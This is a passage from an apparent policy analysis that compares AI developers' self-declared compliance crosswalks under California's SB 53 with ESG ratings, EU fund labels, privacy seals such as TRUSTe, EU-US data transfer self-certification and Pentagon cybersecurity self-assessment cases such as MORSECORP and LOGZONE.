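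The money went to US signatories, although signing there did not predict better ESG scores for their holdings. Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest that American managers had stronger commercial motives for signing, and that unsettled law made some reluctant to act on the principles. US regulators had given conflicting guidance on whether managers could consider ESG factors and still meet their legal duty to clients. After the UK's Law Commission clarified in 2013 that managers there could, British signatories improved their scores relative to non-signatories. This is limited evidence from one legal change in one country, but it suggests that some broken promises result from unclear law as well as opportunism.

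Signatories also described their practices in annual reports to the PRI. In the US, those that claimed to apply ESG methods to all their shares had no better scores than non-signatories, while those that reported applying none had scores 26% of a standard deviation lower. Only the admissions of not using ESG methods were informative, as the theory of cheap talk would suggest.

### How a disclosure category became a label

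The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation shows how a legal reference can become a label. Article 8 applies to funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 to funds that have sustainable investment as their objective. Both require certain disclosures. The fund's manager decides which article applies, so the category is self-declared.

Fund sellers and buyers came to treat the two articles as grades, with Article 9 the higher. Proskauer's *Council position on SFDR reform agreed* describes a widely recognised concern that the rules had become a "quasi-labelling regime" in practice. In late 2022 and early 2023, as more detailed disclosure rules took effect, managers moved many funds from Article 9 to Article 8. This looked like a downgrade to savers who had read the articles as grades, but a fund could change category without selling any shares.

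Buyers could misread references to AI laws in the same way. "Published under SB 53" identifies the statute that required a document and doesn't mean California has approved it. A buyer who sees the phrase beside only one of two models could easily take it for a mark of quality, even though the other developer may be too small for the law to cover.

The European Commission proposed replacing the current system in November 2025. According to Proskauer's *SFDR 2.0 where the reform stands* (2026), the new system would have three voluntary categories, called Sustainable, Transition and ESG Basics. Each would have its own criteria, and in general at least 70% of a fund's portfolio would have to support its strategy. An outsider could check that share against a list of the fund's holdings. The Commission has in effect accepted that the categories need standards if people are going to use them as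 labels.

The reform also aims to simplify the rules and reduce paperwork, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Council agrees position on simpler transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) notes. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 24 June 2026. When Proskauer reviewed the reform that summer, the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations on the final text could start. Disputes remained over fossil fuel investments and an exemption for certain funds sold only to professional investors.

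### What the EU requires of ESG raters

The EU has also started to regulate the raters. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied since 2 July 2026, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the raters under it. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* explains that medium-sized and large raters already operating in the EU had until 2 August to declare that they intended to continue and until 2 November to apply for authorisation. They can keep operating while ESMA decides. Small EU raters can follow lighter rules for three years.

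ESG raters must have written procedures to ensure they analyse all relevant information available to them, according to the European Parliament's *Transparency and integrity of Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) rating activities*. They must also avoid conflicts of interest and separate rating from certain other business. The regulation's third annex, which Lexaris reproduces, requires raters to publish an overview of their methods, including whether a rating assesses past performance or future prospects, and of any changes to those methods. In July, the EU published more detailed rules on disclosure and the separation of business activities, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026).

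A rated company can ask to see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result. The same rule would be sensible for outside reviews of AI frameworks. A developer often knows when a reviewer has missed a passage or used an old version, and it can correct the mistake without having a say in the score.

None of this will necessarily make the ratings agree. In its original proposal, the European Commission left raters in full control of their methods and accepted that their ratings might differ. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) think this is right, because a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure that companies would learn to manipulate. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon had suggested a middle course, in which regulators would require each rater to map its data to a common set of categories. Investors could then see whether two raters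 disagreed about the facts or had covered different topics.

The regulation doesn't treat a company's disclosures about itself as ESG ratings. It also exempts nonprofits that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes. An AI law on the same model would therefore leave out self-declared crosswalks, and probably free scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's index. It would regulate commercial raters, which are still scarce in AI safety.

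### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Berg (2025) argues in *Aggregate Confusion* that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome like loan repayment, which credit raters can eventually check. Two investors can reasonably disagree about whether a company with low emissions and poor labour practices is a good one, and no authority can settle the disagreement.

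An AI crosswalk has a narrower purpose than an ESG rating because it refers to a specific legal text. SB 53 lists ten topics, so two analysts who disagree about scope can usually settle it by reading the list. They also don't have to weigh the topics, since a developer can't make up for a missing section on security with an excellent one on testing. If they disagree about what the law requires, a court can eventually decide. The low correlations between ESG ratings therefore probably overstate how much competent analysts would disagree about compliance with SB 53.

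Legal text does less to resolve disagreement over measurement. The analysts may agree on what a developer has to describe but differ on whether a brief mention is enough. If they assess whether the developer's models are safe rather than whether it complies, they face much the same difficulty as ESG raters, because they have no agreed measure and few outcomes to observe.

ESG investors can compare several ratings of the same company, see how far the raters disagree, and treat any single score with caution. A self-declared AI crosswalk has one author, so customers reading it see only one answer for each row. They would learn how uncertain that answer is only if someone else independently mapped the same framework and published the result.

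## What privacy seals and self-certification show

A website's privacy policy, like a self-declared crosswalk, is a company's own account of its behaviour, and few visitors can check it. Privacy seals were supposed to add an outside opinion. A seal is a logo that a certifier lets a website display if it meets the certifier's rules on personal data.

The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, began offering seals in 1997. Benjamin Edelman (2009) reports in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that a website applied, certified its own practices and paid up to $7,999 a year, and that TRUSTe relied mainly on these self-assessments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later gave a fuller list of checks in its complaint against TRUSTe, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, including scanning software, interviews, documents and manual reviews of the site.

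A site that passed had to display the seal on its privacy policy page. Clicking the seal opened a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the company's name, the seals it held and how long they were valid. Visitors could follow a link from that page to TRUSTe's general requirements, but they could not learn why TRUSTe had decided that the site met them.

Some of the requirements for TRUSTe's seal only repeated existing duties. US law already required companies to let people unsubscribe from marketing emails, and credit card networks already required sites to encrypt card numbers. TRUSTe promoted the seal with a customer's report that it had "built confidence" among visitors, but its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications. A crosswalk has the same problem when its table suggests compliance and a note disclaims it.

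### Untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the seal

Benjamin Edelman tested whether the seal was a good guide to trustworthiness, using about half a million of the most popular websites. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests covered scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

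| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have a TRUSTe seal (0.38% against 0.17%), so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal. The seal was hardly a reason to avoid a site, though, because about 95% of the sites with one were trustworthy.

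His explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are those the other side least wants to attract. People who expect to live long, for example, are more likely to buy an annuity, which pays them until they die. A seal is probably worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. If the certifier barely checks, that site can get one as easily as a good site can. TRUSTe also earned a fee only when it approved a site.

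The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant when he compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. This comparison helps address a simpler explanation for the link, that sites with seals were more complicated and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The link also remained after he accounted for a site's popularity and type.

TRUSTe's website seal placed no restriction on spyware or on how many emails a site sent, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. In its reply to an early version of Benjamin Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman replied that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. The study is therefore better evidence that users would misread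 the seal than that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. A customer who takes a crosswalk to SB 53 as proof that a model is safe would make the same mistake.

TRUSTe also reported that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures suggest that TRUSTe did some real checking, but they don't show that the seal was informative, because that depends on how certified sites compared with sites that never applied.

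The two sides also disagreed about how TRUSTe handled complaints. According to Benjamin Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything or lose its seal. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led it to publicly expel Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. Even if TRUSTe did act before the state, it had already cleared Gratis in 2004. Edelman had cited that clearance as a failure because the lawsuit later revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users.

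### How a good reputation can attract bad members

Benjamin Edelman suggests that visitors may keep trusting an uninformative seal, and sites may keep paying for it, because some users learn slowly, which lets later, worse members profit from the reputation that trustworthy early members created. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this account. By his measure, none of its 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 by January 2006.

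The trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison because he had no measurements from the 1990s and assumed that a site's recent behaviour was a guide to its past behaviour. The figures still show that the membership changed, whether or not individual sites became worse.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly. A site had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. He concludes that this seal had positive but limited value, but the evidence is thin. Only 3 of the seal's 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 in an average group of that size, and the difference is not statistically significant. He writes that the result also held among more complex sites, but his published estimate for those sites points the other way.

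The stricter scheme struggled to grow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its "Reliability" seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, and they were somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal. AI safety may be an easier market for a strict certifier, because only a few companies develop the most capable models and each could afford a much more expensive inspection than a small online shop.

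### TRUSTe's missing reviews

TRUSTe's requirements included an annual review of every member. The FTC alleged that the company skipped this review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also objected to a sentence that TRUSTe had given members for their privacy policies, which described TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying members that still used the old sentence, some of them until autumn 2013.

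The FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe in November 2014 and made the order final the following March (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The order also barred it from misrepresenting its certification process, and each later violation could bring a penalty of up to $16,000. TRUSTe also had to give the FTC more information each year about its children's privacy programme and keep detailed records of the programme for ten years.

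TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year agreements. If so, more than 10,000 reviews were due and most took place. But visitors couldn't tell which sites with seals had been reviewed recently. The FTC didn't allege that the unreviewed sites had mishandled anyone's data, so the case doesn't show how many would have lost their seals if reviewed.

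The failure lasted about seven years, probably because outsiders can't tell when a review has been skipped. OpenAI's promise to assess its compliance framework every 12 months has the same weakness, since OpenAI hasn't promised to publish the result. If it published a dated summary of each assessment, outsiders could at least tell when one was missed.

In a 2010 case, the FTC alleged that another certifier, ControlScan, had issued some of its seals with "little or no verification" of a site's security. TRUSTe settled another case in 2017, with New York's attorney general. According to the law firm Hunton (2017), the state alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan children's pages for outside tracking technology on "most or all" of 32 customers' websites. The alleged failure was potentially more serious than a misleading logo because the FTC had approved TRUSTe to run a programme that companies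 could use to demonstrate compliance with the federal law on children's privacy.

### Self-certification across the Atlantic

Schemes for sending personal data from Europe to the United States resemble a self-declared crosswalk more closely than seals do, because each company vouches for itself. EU law generally prohibits companies from sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. Since 2000, the EU and the US have agreed on three successive schemes (Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield, and now the Data Privacy Framework) that let American companies receive the data if they publicly commit to a set of privacy principles.

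A company certifies to the US Department of Commerce that it complies, and must renew the certification every year. Joining is voluntary, but the FTC can bring a deception case against a company that joins if its public claims are false.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) describes how the current scheme admits members. A company submits a draft privacy policy to the US Department of Commerce, where an official compares it with the scheme's requirements. The official also confirms that the company has registered with the complaints body it named, and may check that the FTC or the Department of Transportation has authority over it. Once the company publishes the policy, the Commerce Department adds it to a public list. By July 2024 the Commerce Department had admitted more than 2,800 companies and rejected 33 applications.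 It usually helps applicants correct their mistakes, so the low number of rejections doesn't necessarily mean that the checks were lax. But officials mostly check text and registrations, so they can confirm that a policy matches the principles without learning whether the company follows it.

### False membership and broken principles

Anyone can catch a false claim of membership on a company's website by checking the public list. To find out whether a listed company follows the principles, an investigator needs to know what happens to the data inside the company.

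The enforcement record reflects this difference. The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 65 cases up to 2023. It doesn't separate the two schemes, so the table divides the cases by date:

| Scheme | In force | FTC cases | What the cases concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | 39 | At least 35 involved false or lapsed membership; 3 arose from alleged privacy violations |
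| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | 26 | Both kinds of claim, sometimes in one case |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | None by October 2024 | – |

Most of the membership cases came in batches. Hunton (2009) reported settlements with six companies over lapsed certifications. Another 14 followed in 2014, including three American football clubs. In August 2015 the FTC charged 13 more. Loeb & Loeb's *Have You Had Your Annual Checkup* (2015) notes that about half of these had failed to renew, while the others had never applied. The proposed settlements banned future misrepresentations, added reporting duties and allowed for penalties if a company broke the order, but imposed no immediate fine.

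A lapsed certificate may be only an administrative mistake. After the first cases of 2014, Hunton reported the FTC's caution that the companies had not necessarily broken any of Safe Harbor's privacy principles. According to the legal commentary site JD Supra, the three Safe Harbor cases about privacy itself were against Google in 2011 and Facebook and Myspace in 2012. All three were large companies whose conduct already attracted attention. A smaller company that renewed its certificate on time but ignored the principles faced a much lower risk of enforcement.

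A company can also make both kinds of false claim. In its case against the political data company Cambridge Analytica, the FTC objected to claims that the company took part in Privacy Shield and that it followed the scheme's principles, according to Bloomberg Law.

The current scheme's first year produced almost no information about how members behaved. The European Commission reports that the Department of Commerce relied mainly on web searches and media checks, and found no company breaking the principles. But a web search can't show that a company shares customer records with an undisclosed partner. If the department had thoroughly inspected 60 randomly chosen members and found no violations, it could have been fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of members were breaking the rules. It can't conclude this from searches that would miss most violations.

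Complaints didn't fill the gap. One complaints body, BBB National Programs, received 87 from people in the EU, but only two were eligible, and it closed both because the individuals stopped responding. Another, VeraSafe, received 26, of which six were eligible. People can't easily complain about misuse of their data that they never see. The FTC had issued no decisions under the scheme by October 2024, although several members were under investigation.

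The Commission asked the department to increase its monitoring and welcomed its plan to automate some checks. According to DataGuidance (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warned that automated checks could not replace individual investigations. Automation would probably catch more lapsed certificates and broken links to privacy policies, failures that outsiders can already find.

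California could see a similar pattern under SB 53. A missing framework or an unexplained edit leaves public evidence, while a breach of the rules on access to model weights does not. If most early cases concerned missing documents, that might only be because those violations were the easiest to prove.

### Why the EU's highest court struck down two schemes

The EU's Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The court's main objection was to the US government, though critics of self-certification sometimes treat the rulings as proof that the practice failed. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), from the campaign group where Schrems is honorary chair, attributes both rulings to US surveillance laws and the lack of remedies in American courts.

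In the second case, as the law firm Orrick (2020) explains, the court found that US national security and law enforcement demands took priority over Privacy Shield's principles. A company could have kept all its promises and still had to give data to the government. The rulings are therefore weak evidence of how many companies followed the principles.

A newer dispute, over the FTC's independence, bears more directly on self-certification. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, so noyb argues that the current scheme has lost its legal basis. It counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision approving the scheme. If the president can dismiss commissioners at will, companies with political influence might also have less reason to fear an investigation.

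EU and US officials disagree with noyb. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein, who directs the Data Privacy Framework at the Department of Commerce, as saying that the FTC keeps its authority to police companies' public commitments. The framework had more than 3,700 members in November. A separate challenge by a French member of parliament was still before the Court of Justice, and Schrems's lawyers were preparing another.

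### The argument for enforceable promises

The best defence of self-certification is that it gives a regulator something to enforce. The FTC's main power over privacy is a general ban on deceptive or unfair business practices. If a company publicly commits to the European principles and then breaks them, the FTC can accuse it of deception, which would be harder if the company had never mentioned them. In December 2020, FTC commissioner Noah Phillips told the US Senate that the agency had brought more than 60 cases enforcing companies' commitments under Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield (Phillips, 2020, *Written Statement of Noah Joshua Phillips*). He added that companies still had to honour promises about data they had received under Privacy Shield, even though the court had struck the scheme down.

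His figure makes enforcement sound broader than it was, since most of the Safe Harbor cases concerned membership. Those cases still had some value because they made the public list more reliable and protected companies that renewed on time from competitors that claimed the same status without renewing.

The defence is weaker for promises that only insiders can check. At a privacy conference that Duball covered, Greenstein said that a complaint has to go through the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration before it reaches the FTC, and that a company "really has to have admitted some fairly serious malfeasance" to get that far. He meant to reassure listeners that most problems are resolved earlier. But a company that breaks its promises without admitting it may never have to explain itself to the FTC, which is supposed to enforce them.

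## What cybersecurity self-assessment shows

US defence contractors also assess their own compliance, but they report it as a score that the government can check. A company that handles sensitive but unclassified military information must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, a NIST security standard, and report a score between −203 and 110. Government assessors and private consultants have since scored some of the same companies against that standard, so those companies' claims can be compared directly with what outsiders found. This makes the scheme the closest parallel to a self-declared crosswalk.

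### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it hasn't met. The Pentagon's scoring method, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces, bases each deduction on the damage the gap could do:

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Limit access to authorised users |
| 3 or 5, depending on how much is in place | 2 | Require a second proof of identity at login |
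| 3 | 14 | Encrypt sensitive information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Escort visitors |
| No score possible without it | 1 | Keep a written security plan for each system |

A company that met none of the scored requirements would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points, which gives the minimum of −203.

Now take a company with five gaps:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Doesn't scan its systems for vulnerabilities | 5 |
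| Requires a second proof of identity from remote users and administrators, but not from other staff | 3 |
| Doesn't encrypt sensitive information on mobile devices | 3 |
| Never tests its response to incidents | 1 |
| Doesn't escort visitors | 1 |

Its score is 110 − 13 = 97. If it had no written plans for closing these gaps, it would lose another 3 points.

The weighted score reflects the importance of the missed requirements, which a coverage figure would hide. A company that misses ten one-point requirements scores 100, while one that misses ten five-point requirements scores 60, even though both have met 91% of the standard.

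The method counts a requirement as unmet until the company has fully implemented it. For example, a company that has introduced two-factor authentication for 75% of its staff and has a plan for the rest has not met the requirement. Under this rule, Anthropic would have to divide its list of commitments that it is "meeting and working towards" into those it meets and those it does not yet meet.

Some judgement remains, because a requirement counts as met if it doesn't apply or if it has a temporary fault that the company is properly fixing. But the version of the method in federal regulations, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, limits that judgement by excluding drafts and unapproved policies as evidence. Assessors must also record why the evidence fell short whenever they mark part of a requirement as unmet.

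The Pentagon doesn't put much trust in the scores that companies give themselves. Its method has three levels of assessment, each with its own confidence rating:

| Assessment | Who does it | What they examine | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own security plan | Low |
| Medium | Government staff | The plan's description of how the contractor meets each requirement | Medium |
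| High | Government staff | The plan, plus evidence such as recent scans, system settings and demonstrations | High |

### MORSECORP: from 104 to −142

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), it admitted that the contracts had required it to do much more than it had done. The agreement gives the sequence:

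| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| 2 May 2022 | It hires a consultant to look for gaps |
| 27 July 2022 | The consultant gives it a score of −142 |
| 19 January 2023 | A whistleblower sues |
| 9 March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about the company's cybersecurity |
| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP replaces the 104 with a new outside score of 57 |
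| October 2023 | It reports 82 |
| May 2024 | It reports 110 |

The consultant found that the company had fully implemented only about 22% of the requirements. That fits the score, because if the gaps had been spread evenly across the weights, the company would have lost 78% of the 313 available points and scored about −134.

The consultant proposed 72 plans for closing the gaps, and 28 of them concerned only documentation. The other 44 involved technical work, and MORSECORP admitted that lacking some of the controls could lead to "significant exploitation of the network". The score of −142 may be somewhat harsh, because a consultant who hopes to be hired for the repairs has little reason to score generously, but it would have to be off by more than 200 points for the original claim to be correct.

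MORSECORP left its score of 104 in place for almost 11 months after the consultant had contradicted it. That is a clearer failure than the original score, because the settlement doesn't establish that anyone at the company knew the score was wrong in January 2021. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first of its kind to rest on a contractor's failure to reevaluate and promptly correct its own score.

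The whistleblower sued under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly submitting false claims for payment. The Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge, so the company could have faced liability even if it had never hired the consultant. This weakens companies' incentive to avoid checking their compliance.

MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million plus interest. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the $4.6 million. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the whistleblower as the company's head of security and notes that the settlement doesn't mention any breach. MORSECORP paid because it had billed the government for protection it wasn't providing, whether or not anyone had exploited the gaps.

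### LOGZONE: from 110 to −170

LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company, had two contracts to manage property for the Navy's oceanographers. On 13 October 2021, it reported a perfect score of 110 on its cybersecurity self-assessment. On 2 February 2024, government assessors gave it −170, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The assessors deducted 280 of a possible 313 points.

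The assessors did a Medium Assessment, so they reviewed LOGZONE's security plan and didn't have to test its systems. Reading how the company said it met each requirement was apparently enough to contradict the perfect score. A badly written plan can make security look worse than it is, but the method gives companies 14 business days to send more evidence or dispute the findings.

A company's security can deteriorate in 28 months, so the two scores alone don't prove that the first was false. But the government alleged that from May 2021 to March 2025 LOGZONE failed to implement all the required controls, and that it knew this when it sent its invoices. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144, about three quarters of the $682,193 it had received under the contracts, plus interest.

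Unlike MORSECORP, LOGZONE admitted nothing in its settlement. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that the claims are only allegations and that there has been no determination of liability.

### How typical are these two companies?

The two cases are probably not very typical. The reported and assessed scores differed by 246 points in one and 280 in the other, on a 313-point scale. Government lawyers have good reason to choose cases where the gap is huge and easy to explain, and they might never pursue a contractor that claimed 100 and deserved 85. The cases show that a wildly wrong score can stand for more than two years, but they can't be used to estimate how many scores are wrong.

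Outsiders can't work this out because only Pentagon staff and the contractor can see a contractor's scores. The Pentagon has both self-reported and assessed scores in one database and could publish a comparison without naming any companies. That comparison could mislead if assessors had concentrated on the most sensitive programmes or the most suspicious scores, so a random sample would be much better.

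The available figures on contractors in general come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported on two surveys by the security companies Kiteworks and CyberSheath. As the headline suggests, contractors had become more confident of their compliance without becoming equally able to prove it. This is plausible, and would be expected if some self-reported scores were too high. But a contractor that lacks good records may still have good security, and a survey of confidence can't replace a second assessment.

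### Why the government could catch these claims

The defence scheme differs from California's SB 53 in four ways that matter for detection:

| | Defence contracts | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A score under rules the government wrote | A description in the developer's own words |
| Access | The government can inspect | No routine inspections |
| Insiders | Can sue and receive a share of the money | Have protection from retaliation, but no share of a fine |
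| Penalty | Up to three times the government's loss, plus fines | Up to $1 million per violation |

A numerical score leaves less room for argument about what the company meant. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, the company could answer that the wording was ambiguous. MORSECORP could have disputed individual deductions, but it couldn't have blamed ambiguous wording for the gap between 104 and −142. This works only because the contractor doesn't choose the requirements or the weights. An AI developer that invented its own safety score could set the weights to suit its strengths.

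A standard contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to give the government access to the "facilities, systems, and personnel" it needs for a Medium or High Assessment.

Inspectors can't visit every company, so insiders matter too. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* explains that the False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A head of security knows far more than an outside auditor could learn in a week but risks a career by speaking up, and $851,000 partly compensates for that risk. LOGZONE's case had no whistleblower. Inspection and whistleblowing each caught a company that the other had not, which is a reason to have both.

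Damages grow with the money at stake, so a large contractor can't treat the penalty as a small fixed cost. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) notes that LOGZONE paid twice the amount classed as restitution, whereas a company that loses at trial typically pays three times the damages. MORSECORP also paid double. Whether penalties of this size deter false scores depends on the chance of being caught.

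An AI developer could be liable under the same law if it sold a model to the US government and knowingly billed for it while breaking a safety requirement that mattered to the contract. The law would not cover a crosswalk published for ordinary customers.

### SolarWinds and the claim to follow a framework

A claim without a score is much harder to test, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it sued SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products, which gave them a way into US government agencies. SolarWinds had told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and had good controls on passwords and access. The SEC, which polices what listed companies tell investors, alleged in October 2023 that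 the company's internal documents contradicted the statement.

The claim about following the NIST framework was hard to test because the framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. A company can reasonably claim to follow it if it uses the framework to look for its own weaknesses, even if it finds many. SolarWinds also argued that the SEC had relied on an assessment against a different NIST document, so the dispute was partly about a crosswalk: whether poor results under one document showed that the company wasn't following the other.

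In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let the fraud claims over its Security Statement continue. He focused on the passages about passwords and access, in which the company described its own practices. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, before a trial, so no court decided whether the statement was false. The ruling still gives companies reason to be careful, because it treated a web page written for customers as something that could mislead investors. OpenAI's phrase "informed by", applied to NIST's AI framework, would be even harder to disprove than SolarWinds's claim that it "follows" NIST's cybersecurity framework.

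The SolarWinds hack also led the Biden administration to require self-attestation from companies that sell software to federal agencies. From 2024, a supplier could use a common form to declare that it followed a list of secure development practices based on NIST guidance. The form produced no score, so a company with excellent practices and one that barely qualified would submit the same declaration. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left each agency to decide whether to ask for the form.

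### The move to outside assessment, and the pause

The Pentagon had meanwhile been preparing to rely less on contractors' own scores. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme sorts contracts into three levels. SecurityWeek explains that contractors at Level 2 must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, with compliance checked by either the contractor or a private assessor, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for protection against the most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, so a contractor that reports a perfect 110 is not claiming to be safe from them. Government staff assess Level 3 compliance every three years.

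Phase 1 of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have started a year later and made outside assessment a condition of many contracts, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. Wakeman reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) that contractors would continue to assess themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), officials also had to remove outside assessment requirements from contracts that already included them.

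Cost was the main reason. In a memo quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that the programme imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens", especially on small businesses. The US Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small company as much as $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). LOGZONE's two Navy contracts brought in $682,193 over about four years, so certification at that price would have taken 87% of the revenue. The complaint is clearly not frivolous, although the estimate is an upper figure and one certificate can support several contracts.

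GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, also found that the Pentagon had not documented what it would do if the programme had too few private assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of verifying companies' claims. GovConWire reported that the head of the Small Business Administration put the number of affected small businesses at more than 100,000. Assessing even a tenth of them every three years would take more than 3,000 assessments a year.

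Davies also objects that the programme concentrates too much on a company's security at one moment. MORSECORP's record supports this objection. Its score rose by 252 points in under two years, and another company's could fall as fast while its three-year certificate remained valid. But this is an argument for more frequent checks, and a self-assessment can be equally out of date, as MORSECORP's was.

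Defenders of certification include Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, who argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the private assessors, says it would support less duplicate paperwork and more consistent interpretation of the rules. It has an interest in keeping outside assessment, just as contractors have an interest in avoiding its cost. Universities that do defence research want more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026).

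SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Companies that would have to pay for certification had the strongest reason to respond, so the responses are better evidence of the programme's unpopularity than of its value. By late October, the task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

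Phase 2's original start date has passed, and the Pentagon still relies on self-assessments and on evaluations by its own staff. A staff evaluation caught LOGZONE, and this kind of check costs a contractor far less than certification, but its value depends on how many contractors the government can assess. Most of the rest will have only a self-reported score, to which the Pentagon assigns low confidence under its own method.

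Some contractors are seeking certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. These respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. But a voluntary certificate could be a useful signal in Spence's sense if the assessors are strict. A company with nearly all the controls in place pays mainly for the assessment, while a company in MORSECORP's position in 2022 would first have to pay for most of the controls.

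## Which checks separate real compliance from a paper claim

Outside checks differ in what they can reveal. An assessor can read a company's documents, certify its management system, sample its records or try to defeat its safeguards. The table runs from the cheapest check to the most revealing, and gives an empty crosswalk that would still pass each one:

| Check | What it can show | Empty crosswalk that would still pass |
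|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | The company's text covers the obligation | Staff have never carried out the commitments |
| Certifying the management system | The company has procedures for setting and reviewing its policies, and staff use them | The procedures run on time, but the limits are so loose that nothing ever breaches them |
| Sampling records | A control operated in the cases the assessor picked | The control runs every time and stops nothing |
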